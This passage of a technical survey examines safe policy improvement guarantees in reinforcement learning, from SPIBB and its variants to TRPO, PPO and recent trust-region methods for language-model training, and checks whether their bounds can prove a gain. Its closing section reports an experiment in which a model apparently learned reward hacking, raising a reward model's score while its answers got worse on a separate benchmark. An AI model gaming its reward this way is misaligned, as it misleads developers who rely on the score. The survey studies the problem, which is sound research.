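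The proof of the guarantee uses the same idea. It treats any thinly recorded actions that the baseline takes after a well-recorded one as part of the environment. What remains is a problem in which every choice has at least N records, so the model's errors are limited. With values scaled as in the earlier sections, the gain is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

G − 4R/(1 − γ) · √[(2/N) · ln(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S|/δ)],

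where G is the gain predicted by the model, |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. There is no mixing weight. Where there are enough records, the policy can switch completely, and the threshold controls the risk.

In the main experiment, a program had to cross a 5 × 5 grid in which a quarter of moves went in the wrong direction. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of logs for each log size, from 10 to 10,000 runs, and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1%.

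Ordinary policy iteration in the estimated model improved on the baseline on average, but its worst results were sometimes far below the baseline even with large logs, because some actions had only one or two records. SPIBB with a threshold of 20 was safe even in its worst 1% of results and came close to the best policy when the logs were large. The method of Thomas and colleagues was nearly safe but fell well short of the best policy. A method that planned for the worst possible model stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and did not head for the goal.

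These results do not follow from the theorem. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound permits a loss of about 128 in an experiment where no policy can lose more than 0.4.

SPIBB is most useful when the baseline is good. In randomly generated problems with a strong baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline, ordinary policy iteration was safe and learned faster from small logs.

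### Which variants have a guarantee?

Several variants relax the copying rule. Laroche and colleagues' own variant lets the new policy take an action with few records less often than the baseline does, but never more often. It usually did better than the original and was often safer, but it has no guarantee, because the new policy may drop a good action whose few records happen to be bad.

*Soft-SPIBB* allows small changes to the probability of every action, with tighter limits for actions with fewer records. Its inventors presented it as provably safe. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) found that one of the two supporting theorems did not apply to the algorithm and that the other depended on a false assumption.

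The assumption is that uncertainty grows by a factor of less than 1/γ, on average, from one decision to the next. Uncertainty here is proportional to 1/√(number of records). Suppose a state leads at random to one of n final states. The final states share the first state's visits, so their average uncertainty is at least √n times as large. Two final states therefore break the assumption for any γ above 0.71. In randomly generated problems, Scholl and colleagues found no case with γ above 0.6 where the assumption held everywhere.

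The repaired method requires that, in every state, the new policy's average action value, estimated from logged returns, be at least the baseline's. This is the condition of the policy improvement theorem with estimated values in place of true ones, so by the performance difference lemma, the new policy can perform worse than the baseline only because of estimation errors.

| Variant | Rule for thinly recorded actions | Proven guarantee? |
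|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Copy the baseline | Yes |
| Relaxed SPIBB | Never take them more often | No |
| Soft-SPIBB | Change them only slightly | No, the proof fails |
| Repaired Soft-SPIBB | Change them slightly, with no estimated loss in any state | Yes |
| Lower Soft-SPIBB | Limit increases only | No |

The last variant, also from Scholl and colleagues, performed best of the five in their experiments, both on average and in the worst 1%. An operator who wants a proof therefore has to accept somewhat worse results in practice.

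### How much data do the guarantees need?

Scholl and colleagues also calculated how much data a useful guarantee would require in Wet Chicken, a problem with 25 states and five actions, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. The baseline scored about 30 and the best policy 43. To limit the loss to 8, SPIBB would need a minimum number of records of each action in each state before changing the baseline. They put this minimum at 1.8 million, though their formula gives 2.1 million at the 5% failure rate they specify. In the experiments where SPIBB performed well, the minimum was set to 7.

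The repaired Soft-SPIBB needs less data. With a million logged decisions and a bound that accounts for the variance of returns, the worst 1% of its policies had an average return of 35.4, compared with 29.5 for the baseline. But the theorem guaranteed a return of only 21.5, which is below the baseline's.

Knowledge about the environment can reduce the data needed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools the records of actions known to follow the same probabilities. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere, so every move helps to estimate it. The paper also removes actions that cannot be part of any best policy. In some test problems, each technique reduced the data needed for a given performance by a factor of about 100. But pooling is risky because one wrong estimate affects many states,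 and some of the worst results fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB.

Engelen and colleagues used a tighter bound from *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023), but their guarantees were still loose. In Taxi, a standard test problem, a threshold of 200 records and a 5% failure rate gave a permitted loss of about 2,895, far larger than any loss they observed. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the permitted loss only from 41 to 19.

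Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the amount of data needed for a tight guarantee as prohibitively large. They also note that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe to fall back on. Their method adds a *shield*, which uses the logs to estimate how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state, and rules out actions whose risk could be too high given the uncertainty in the data. In most of their tests on four problems, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case results, particularly when data were scarce. To build the shield, the operator must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not the probabilities of those transitions.

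## What is left of the guarantee in deep learning and language models?

Deep CPI keeps the mixture but no longer has the guarantee. Most other deep reinforcement learning methods drop the mixture and instead adjust the parameters of a single network, limiting how far the new policy's action probabilities can move from the old one's. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that a guarantee like Kakade and Langford's also holds for this kind of update. But the paper's practical method, TRPO, departs from the proof, and the methods now used to train language models depart further.

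### From a mixing weight to a distance

Let D be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state, and A_max the largest absolute advantage of any action. The theorem covers every new policy, whether or not it is a mixture:

gain ≥ 𝔸/(1 − γ) − 4γ · A_max · D²/(1 − γ)².

Here 𝔸 is the new policy's single-step score against the old one. The first term, 𝔸/(1 − γ), is the *predicted gain*, which most papers call the surrogate objective.

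One of the two proofs replaces the coin with a *coupling*, which draws both policies' actions jointly so that they agree as often as possible. In every state, the two actions differ with probability at most D. The new policy gains or loses relative to the old one only when the actions differ, so its expected advantage in a state is at most 2D · A_max in absolute value. Runs of the two policies reach different states only after their actions have differed at an earlier step, which is also unlikely when D is small. The penalty comes from multiplying the advantage bound by the probability of an earlier difference, so it is of order D², just as the penalty for a mixture is of order α².

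In example A, mixing in b with weight α gives D = α and A_max = 0.05, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.1α − 18α². This bound is positive for weights below 0.0056, about half the limit from Kakade and Langford's theorem for the same mixture.

However good the new policy is, the right side of the theorem can be positive only if D is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), because the score is at most 2D · A_max. With γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.005.

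An algorithm that always chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed gain never lowers the value. Keeping the old policy has a guaranteed gain of 0, so the chosen policy has a guaranteed gain of at least 0. This argument requires exact advantages.

### Where does the proof stop applying?

Schulman and colleagues restate the theorem using KL divergence, which is never smaller than the square of the total variation distance. The penalty becomes the largest KL divergence in any state times 4γ · A_max/(1 − γ)², which is 39,600 · A_max at γ = 0.99. They note that a penalty this large would make the steps very small, so they instead limit the KL divergence to a value the operator chooses, and then relax that limit.

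| Version | Limit on the change | Does the theorem prove an improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical algorithm | Penalty on the largest KL divergence | Yes, with exact advantages |
| First approximation | Chosen limit on the largest KL divergence | Only if the limit is small enough for the score |
| TRPO in practice | Chosen limit on the average KL divergence | No |
| PPO | Clipped probability ratios | No |

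TRPO limits the average divergence between the old and new policies over the states the old policy visits. Schulman and colleagues call this a heuristic approximation, which they use because limiting the divergence in every state separately would be impractical.

In Example A, the new policy can do worse than the old one even when the two differ very little on average. Suppose the new policy plays b in H one time in a hundred and always plays b in F. The old policy never visits F, so the average total variation distance and the average KL divergence are both about 0.01. The predicted gain is 0.001. But whenever the new policy plays b in H, it goes on to play b in F, and the true result is a loss of 0.0035. Playing b in H half as often roughly halves the distance, the divergence and the loss, so no limit on the average, however tight, can rule out this kind of loss.

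In experiments, Schulman and colleagues found that limiting the average worked about as well as limiting the maximum. TRPO learned simulated swimming, hopping and walking, and tended to improve steadily with little tuning.

The *vine* version of TRPO collects its data much as the single-step test does. It resets a simulator to selected states, tries several actions in each, and then follows the current policy for a short run. It uses the same random numbers for every action tried in a state, which removes much of the noise from the comparison. The more common version of TRPO learns from ordinary runs, so it does not need a simulator that can return to earlier states.

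*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), introduced in 2017, replaces the limit with a simpler rule called *clipping*. For each action in the data, the program divides the action's new probability by its old one. With the usual setting of 0.2, raising this ratio above 1.2 for a good action or lowering it below 0.8 for a bad one does not improve the training objective any further. Updates for other actions can still push the ratio out of this range, because all the probabilities come from the same network.

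*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports earlier findings that PPO cannot enforce a strict trust region. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), research from 2020 showed that implementation details matter more than clipping. PPO works well in practice, but *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) describes its theoretical understanding as still largely open.

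### How far do practical updates exceed the theory?

Sandhu and Parr compare CPI's limit of 0.0025 at γ = 0.99 with Muesli, a deep reinforcement learning method that favours updates with a total variation distance of up to 0.46, which is 184 times CPI's limit.

They also cite measurements in which TRPO and PPO kept the average KL divergence at around 0.05, and call this at least 20 times too large. They get the 20 by dividing a KL divergence by a mixing weight, but the two are on different scales. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence, so a KL divergence of 0.00005 in every state is enough to keep D within the theorem's limit of 0.005. The measured average of 0.05 is about a thousand times 0.00005.

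Updates of this size are not necessarily harmful. In example A, the largest mixing weight that helps is 40 times the largest the 2015 theorem allows. But when PPO improves a policy, the theorem does not explain why.

### What changes when each step is a token?

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a single reward usually follows the complete response. Rewards are not discounted, so the number of tokens, T, replaces the horizon 1/(1 − γ). Recent training methods, such as the one in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), still start from the 2015 theorem.

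The policy that writes the responses also differs from the policy being trained, even before any update. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list three causes. The software that generates text rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model. In *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parts for each token, a tiny rounding difference can change which parts are used. The same token can then have a probability of 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other. Large systems may also learn from responses that a slightly older version of the model wrote.

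If the total variation distance is at most ε at every token, the predicted gain differs from the true one by at most 2T(T − 1)ε², where T is the number of tokens in the response. The bound is proportional to the number of pairs of tokens, as in the argument about one deviation or two. A response of 4,096 tokens contains about 8.4 million pairs, and each can add up to 4ε² to the error. With a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, Li and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,677, although the reward only ranges from 0 to 1.

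Their tighter bounds use different limits on how much the text written so far can differ between the two policies. The last column also assumes a measured total variation distance of at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for whole responses.

| Bound | How the limit on the difference grows | Using KL divergence only | Using total variation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | With every token, without a cap | 1,677 | 839 |
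| Coupling | With every token, up to a maximum of 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-marginal | With the square root of the number of tokens | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | Not at all, as it uses the distance between whole responses | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues describe this as a 409-fold improvement, from 1,677 to 4.1, but those two figures come from different measurements. By either measurement alone, the improvement is about 205-fold.

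They also call the result the first non-vacuous guarantee for long responses, but 4.1 is still larger than the whole reward range. If the distributions of whole responses differ by only 0.05, the average reward can change by at most 0.05. Proving an improvement in this setting would require a predicted gain above 4.1, about 80 times the largest possible change.

### Leaving out whole responses

All of these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token. Li and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping cannot control this divergence, because clipping only changes how individual tokens contribute to the update. Their alternative, *trust region masking*, works on whole responses.

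1. Store the probabilities that the model used when it wrote each response.
2. Calculate the current policy's probabilities for the same text.
3. Calculate the KL divergence between the two at every token.
4. If it exceeds a threshold at any token, leave the whole response out of the update.

The program still divides the update by the full number of responses, so leaving some out makes the update smaller.

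The experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on mathematics problems and tested on AIME25, a set of competition problems. Training was less stable with PPO's clipping than with no clipping. Masking kept it stable, whether the threshold applied to the largest divergence in a response or to the average. When both thresholds were loosened, masking worked only if it used the two together.

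The threshold for the largest divergence in the successful run was 0.05, which is 500 times the value used to compute the table of bounds. These results therefore support masking as a practical technique but do not test the guarantee.

Li and colleagues explain that masking cannot supply the guarantee by itself either. The theorem requires the divergence to be below the threshold in every text the model could reach. Masking removes responses only when this condition fails, and then the theorem does not apply. They recommend checking that the program keeps more than 70% of responses, as a sign that the condition holds, but even one rejected response shows that it fails somewhere.

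They also derive a bound that does not need this condition. It subtracts three amounts from the predicted gain on the accepted responses: a limit B on the prediction error, the share of rejected responses, and the total variation distance between the two distributions of whole responses. This bound can never prove an improvement, because the amounts subtracted are always at least as large as the predicted gain. The true gain on the accepted responses is at most the total variation distance, and the predicted gain exceeds the true gain by at most B.

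Masking also favours short answers. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, the program keeps about 90% of 1,000-token responses but only 37% of 10,000-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that average over the response to reduce this bias. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that changes to early tokens matter more because they affect more of the text that follows, and proposes stricter limits near the start.

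### A rare token and a common one

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with clipping. A language model chooses from a huge vocabulary in which most tokens are very unlikely, and a ratio exaggerates changes in the probabilities of these tokens.

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Does PPO clip it? |
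|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Yes |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | No |

PPO blocks further increases for the rare token but allows the change to the common one, which moves 19 times as much probability. The total variation distance equals half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's choices. Clipping uses |r − 1| for only the one token the model sampled, which is a very noisy estimate of that average.

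Their method, DPPO, uses an estimate of the distance instead. If the estimate is above a threshold, typically 0.15 or 0.2, DPPO blocks updates that would move the token's probability further from its old value. It always allows updates that move the probability back. Comparing the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the probability of the token the model wrote. Another version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens. Both can underestimate the true distance, but they performed about equally well.

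Qi and colleagues first tested stability with a small model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A stable method should therefore approach a perfect score, and DPPO did. Methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, even with a very low learning rate. A method with a trust region also collapsed when it measured the change from recalculated probabilities rather than from those the model had used to write the responses.

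They traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of updates, which sharply lowered the probability of a likely token in a poorly rewarded response. Blocking only the updates that lowered a probability by 0.5 or more stabilised training, but raising that threshold to 0.8 did not.

In five larger experiments with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached better final results than a variant of GRPO, a form of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. These experiments are good evidence that measuring the change in probability works better than measuring the ratio. But most of them allowed responses of about 16,000 tokens. At that length, the quadratic bound in the same paper can be positive only if the distance is below about 0.00006 at every token, and the threshold of 0.2 is over 3,000 times larger.

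Limiting the update can also reduce how much a policy improves. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) trained two models repeatedly on a fixed batch of responses to 1,000 prompts. Training programs typically discard a batch after about four updates, but the models needed dozens to learn all they could from this one. Continuing too long made the policy drift and destabilized training, and a tighter KL limit only lowered the best result. They therefore train a temporary policy with weak limits, then train the original policy to imitate it within a trust region. The final policy did as well or better while staying much closer to the original.

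### Which bounds can prove a gain?

A quick way to test any bound of the form "predicted gain minus penalty" is to see which term shrinks faster as the change gets smaller. If the operator mixes the new policy into the old one with weight s, the predicted gain is proportional to s. If the penalty is proportional to s², as with Kakade and Langford's mixtures, a small enough change guarantees improvement whenever the predicted gain is positive.

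If the penalty is also proportional to s, making the change smaller never helps. The bound can still limit the possible loss from the update, but it cannot prove a gain if the penalty is at least as large as the largest possible predicted gain, as in the two examples below.

Qi and colleagues give two bounds for language models. One has a penalty proportional to the square of the largest distance at any token, and it passes the test. They recommend the other for long responses:

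gain ≥ predicted gain − 4ξD̄.

Here ξ is the largest absolute reward, and D̄ is the total variation distance summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over the old policy's responses. The predicted gain is at most 2ξD̄, because each token adds at most 2ξ times the distance at that token. The right side of the bound is therefore never above −2ξD̄, so the bound cannot prove that any update is an improvement.

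No proof can fix this using the average distance alone. In example A, the policy that always plays b in F causes a loss proportional to the average distance, however small that distance is. A bound needs some information about states that the old policy seldom visits. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) mentions a guarantee of steady improvement alongside its limit on the summed average distance, but for the same reason, that limit cannot provide the guarantee by itself.

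Sandhu and Parr's main text contains a bound for CPI with the same problem. In this reference's scaling, with R = 1 and exact values, its penalty is 2α/(1 − γ)². The mixture's predicted gain is at most α/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the penalty is at least 200 times the predicted gain, whatever the weight. The bound in their supplement has a penalty proportional to α² and passes the test.

Li and colleagues' mixed bound also passes, because it multiplies the largest distance at a token by the distance between whole responses. In their numerical example, a predicted gain of 0.05 would start to exceed the bound if the change were about 80 times smaller, but the proven gain would then be a tiny fraction of 0.05.

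### Collecting data where the next policy will go

All the methods so far keep the new policy close to the old one so that the old data remain relevant. Sandhu and Parr propose changing the data instead. Their method uses two policies. The *target policy*, which the program evaluates, stays fixed for several rounds. The *behavioural policy* collects the data and changes a little each round, using the latest estimates of the target policy's values. When those estimates settle, or after a maximum number of rounds, the behavioural policy becomes the new target.

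In example A, the behavioural policy would start to play b in H and so reach F. Data from F would show that a is better there, and the next target would play b in H and a in F. That policy's value is 0.553, compared with 0.5 for the baseline and 0.316 for always playing b.

Sandhu and Parr prove a guarantee for the switch. With R = 1,

gain ≥ [𝔸_next − e − 2δ]/(1 − γ).

Here 𝔸_next is the new target's estimated advantage over the old one, averaged over the states that the new target visits. The term e is the average error of the action values on the training data. In every state, the last change to the behavioural policy must be at most δ(1 − γ) in total variation distance.

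The penalty 2δ is first-order, but only in the last small change to the behavioural policy. The gain comes from all the changes since the previous switch, so the gain can stay large while δ shrinks. The condition is still strict. If 𝔸_next is 0.01, e is 0.002 and γ is 0.99, the last change must be below 0.00004 in every state. The program also cannot measure e directly, so it checks whether the value estimates have stopped changing.

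Sandhu and Parr applied the idea to PPO and first tested it on Four Rooms, a grid where the program must get from the top left room to the bottom right corner. Ordinary PPO's performance collapsed after about 80 of 195 rounds. Its value estimates became too high along the left wall, and the policy learned to avoid the bottom left room. With little new data from that room, the policy lost its ability to act well there, but random moves still sometimes led into it. Performance later recovered, mainly because the policy got better at avoiding the room, but PPO never settled on the best policy.

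The modified version kept its first target, a policy that moves at random, for 30 rounds. By then, the behavioural policy had collected plenty of data near the goal. The program went on to find the best policy, using 40 switches in total.

On larger benchmarks, they tested one version that switches at fixed intervals and another that waits for the estimates to settle.

| Benchmark | Version | Median score, relative to PPO | Size of target change, relative to PPO | Size of behavioural change, relative to PPO |
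|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Atari games | Fixed intervals | 104% | 6.1 times | 0.94 times |
| 16 Atari games | Waits for estimates | 105% | 2.0 times | 0.70 times |
| 12 control tasks | Fixed intervals | 97% | 14.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 control tasks | Waits for estimates | 100% | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |

On Atari, the version that waits did significantly better than PPO in six games and significantly worse in none. The researchers used a lenient significance level of 10% and only five training runs per game, but chance alone would rarely produce six such wins. On the control tasks, which simulate moving bodies, waiting helped little or not at all. Sandhu and Parr suspect that reweighting the behavioural policy's data to evaluate the target policy adds too much noise in these tasks.

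The Atari results suggest that a large change of target can be safe if the program already has data from the states the new target will visit. They do not show that small steps are unnecessary, because the behavioural policy still used PPO's clipping.

### What if the reward is wrong?

Every guarantee here concerns the average reward the program receives. If that reward is a poor measure of what the operator wants, a proven improvement can make the results worse.

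Qi and colleagues saw this in one of their experiments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model using a *reward model*, a second network that scores responses, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark for open-ended answers. After 150 steps of DPPO, the model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, had risen from 59% to 81%. By step 450, the reward model's average score had risen further, from 51 to 70, but the later versions did worse on AlpacaEval than the step-150 version. Qi and colleagues attribute this to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its score without giving better answers. A trust region does not prevent this, because it only limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, and many small updates can add up to a large change.
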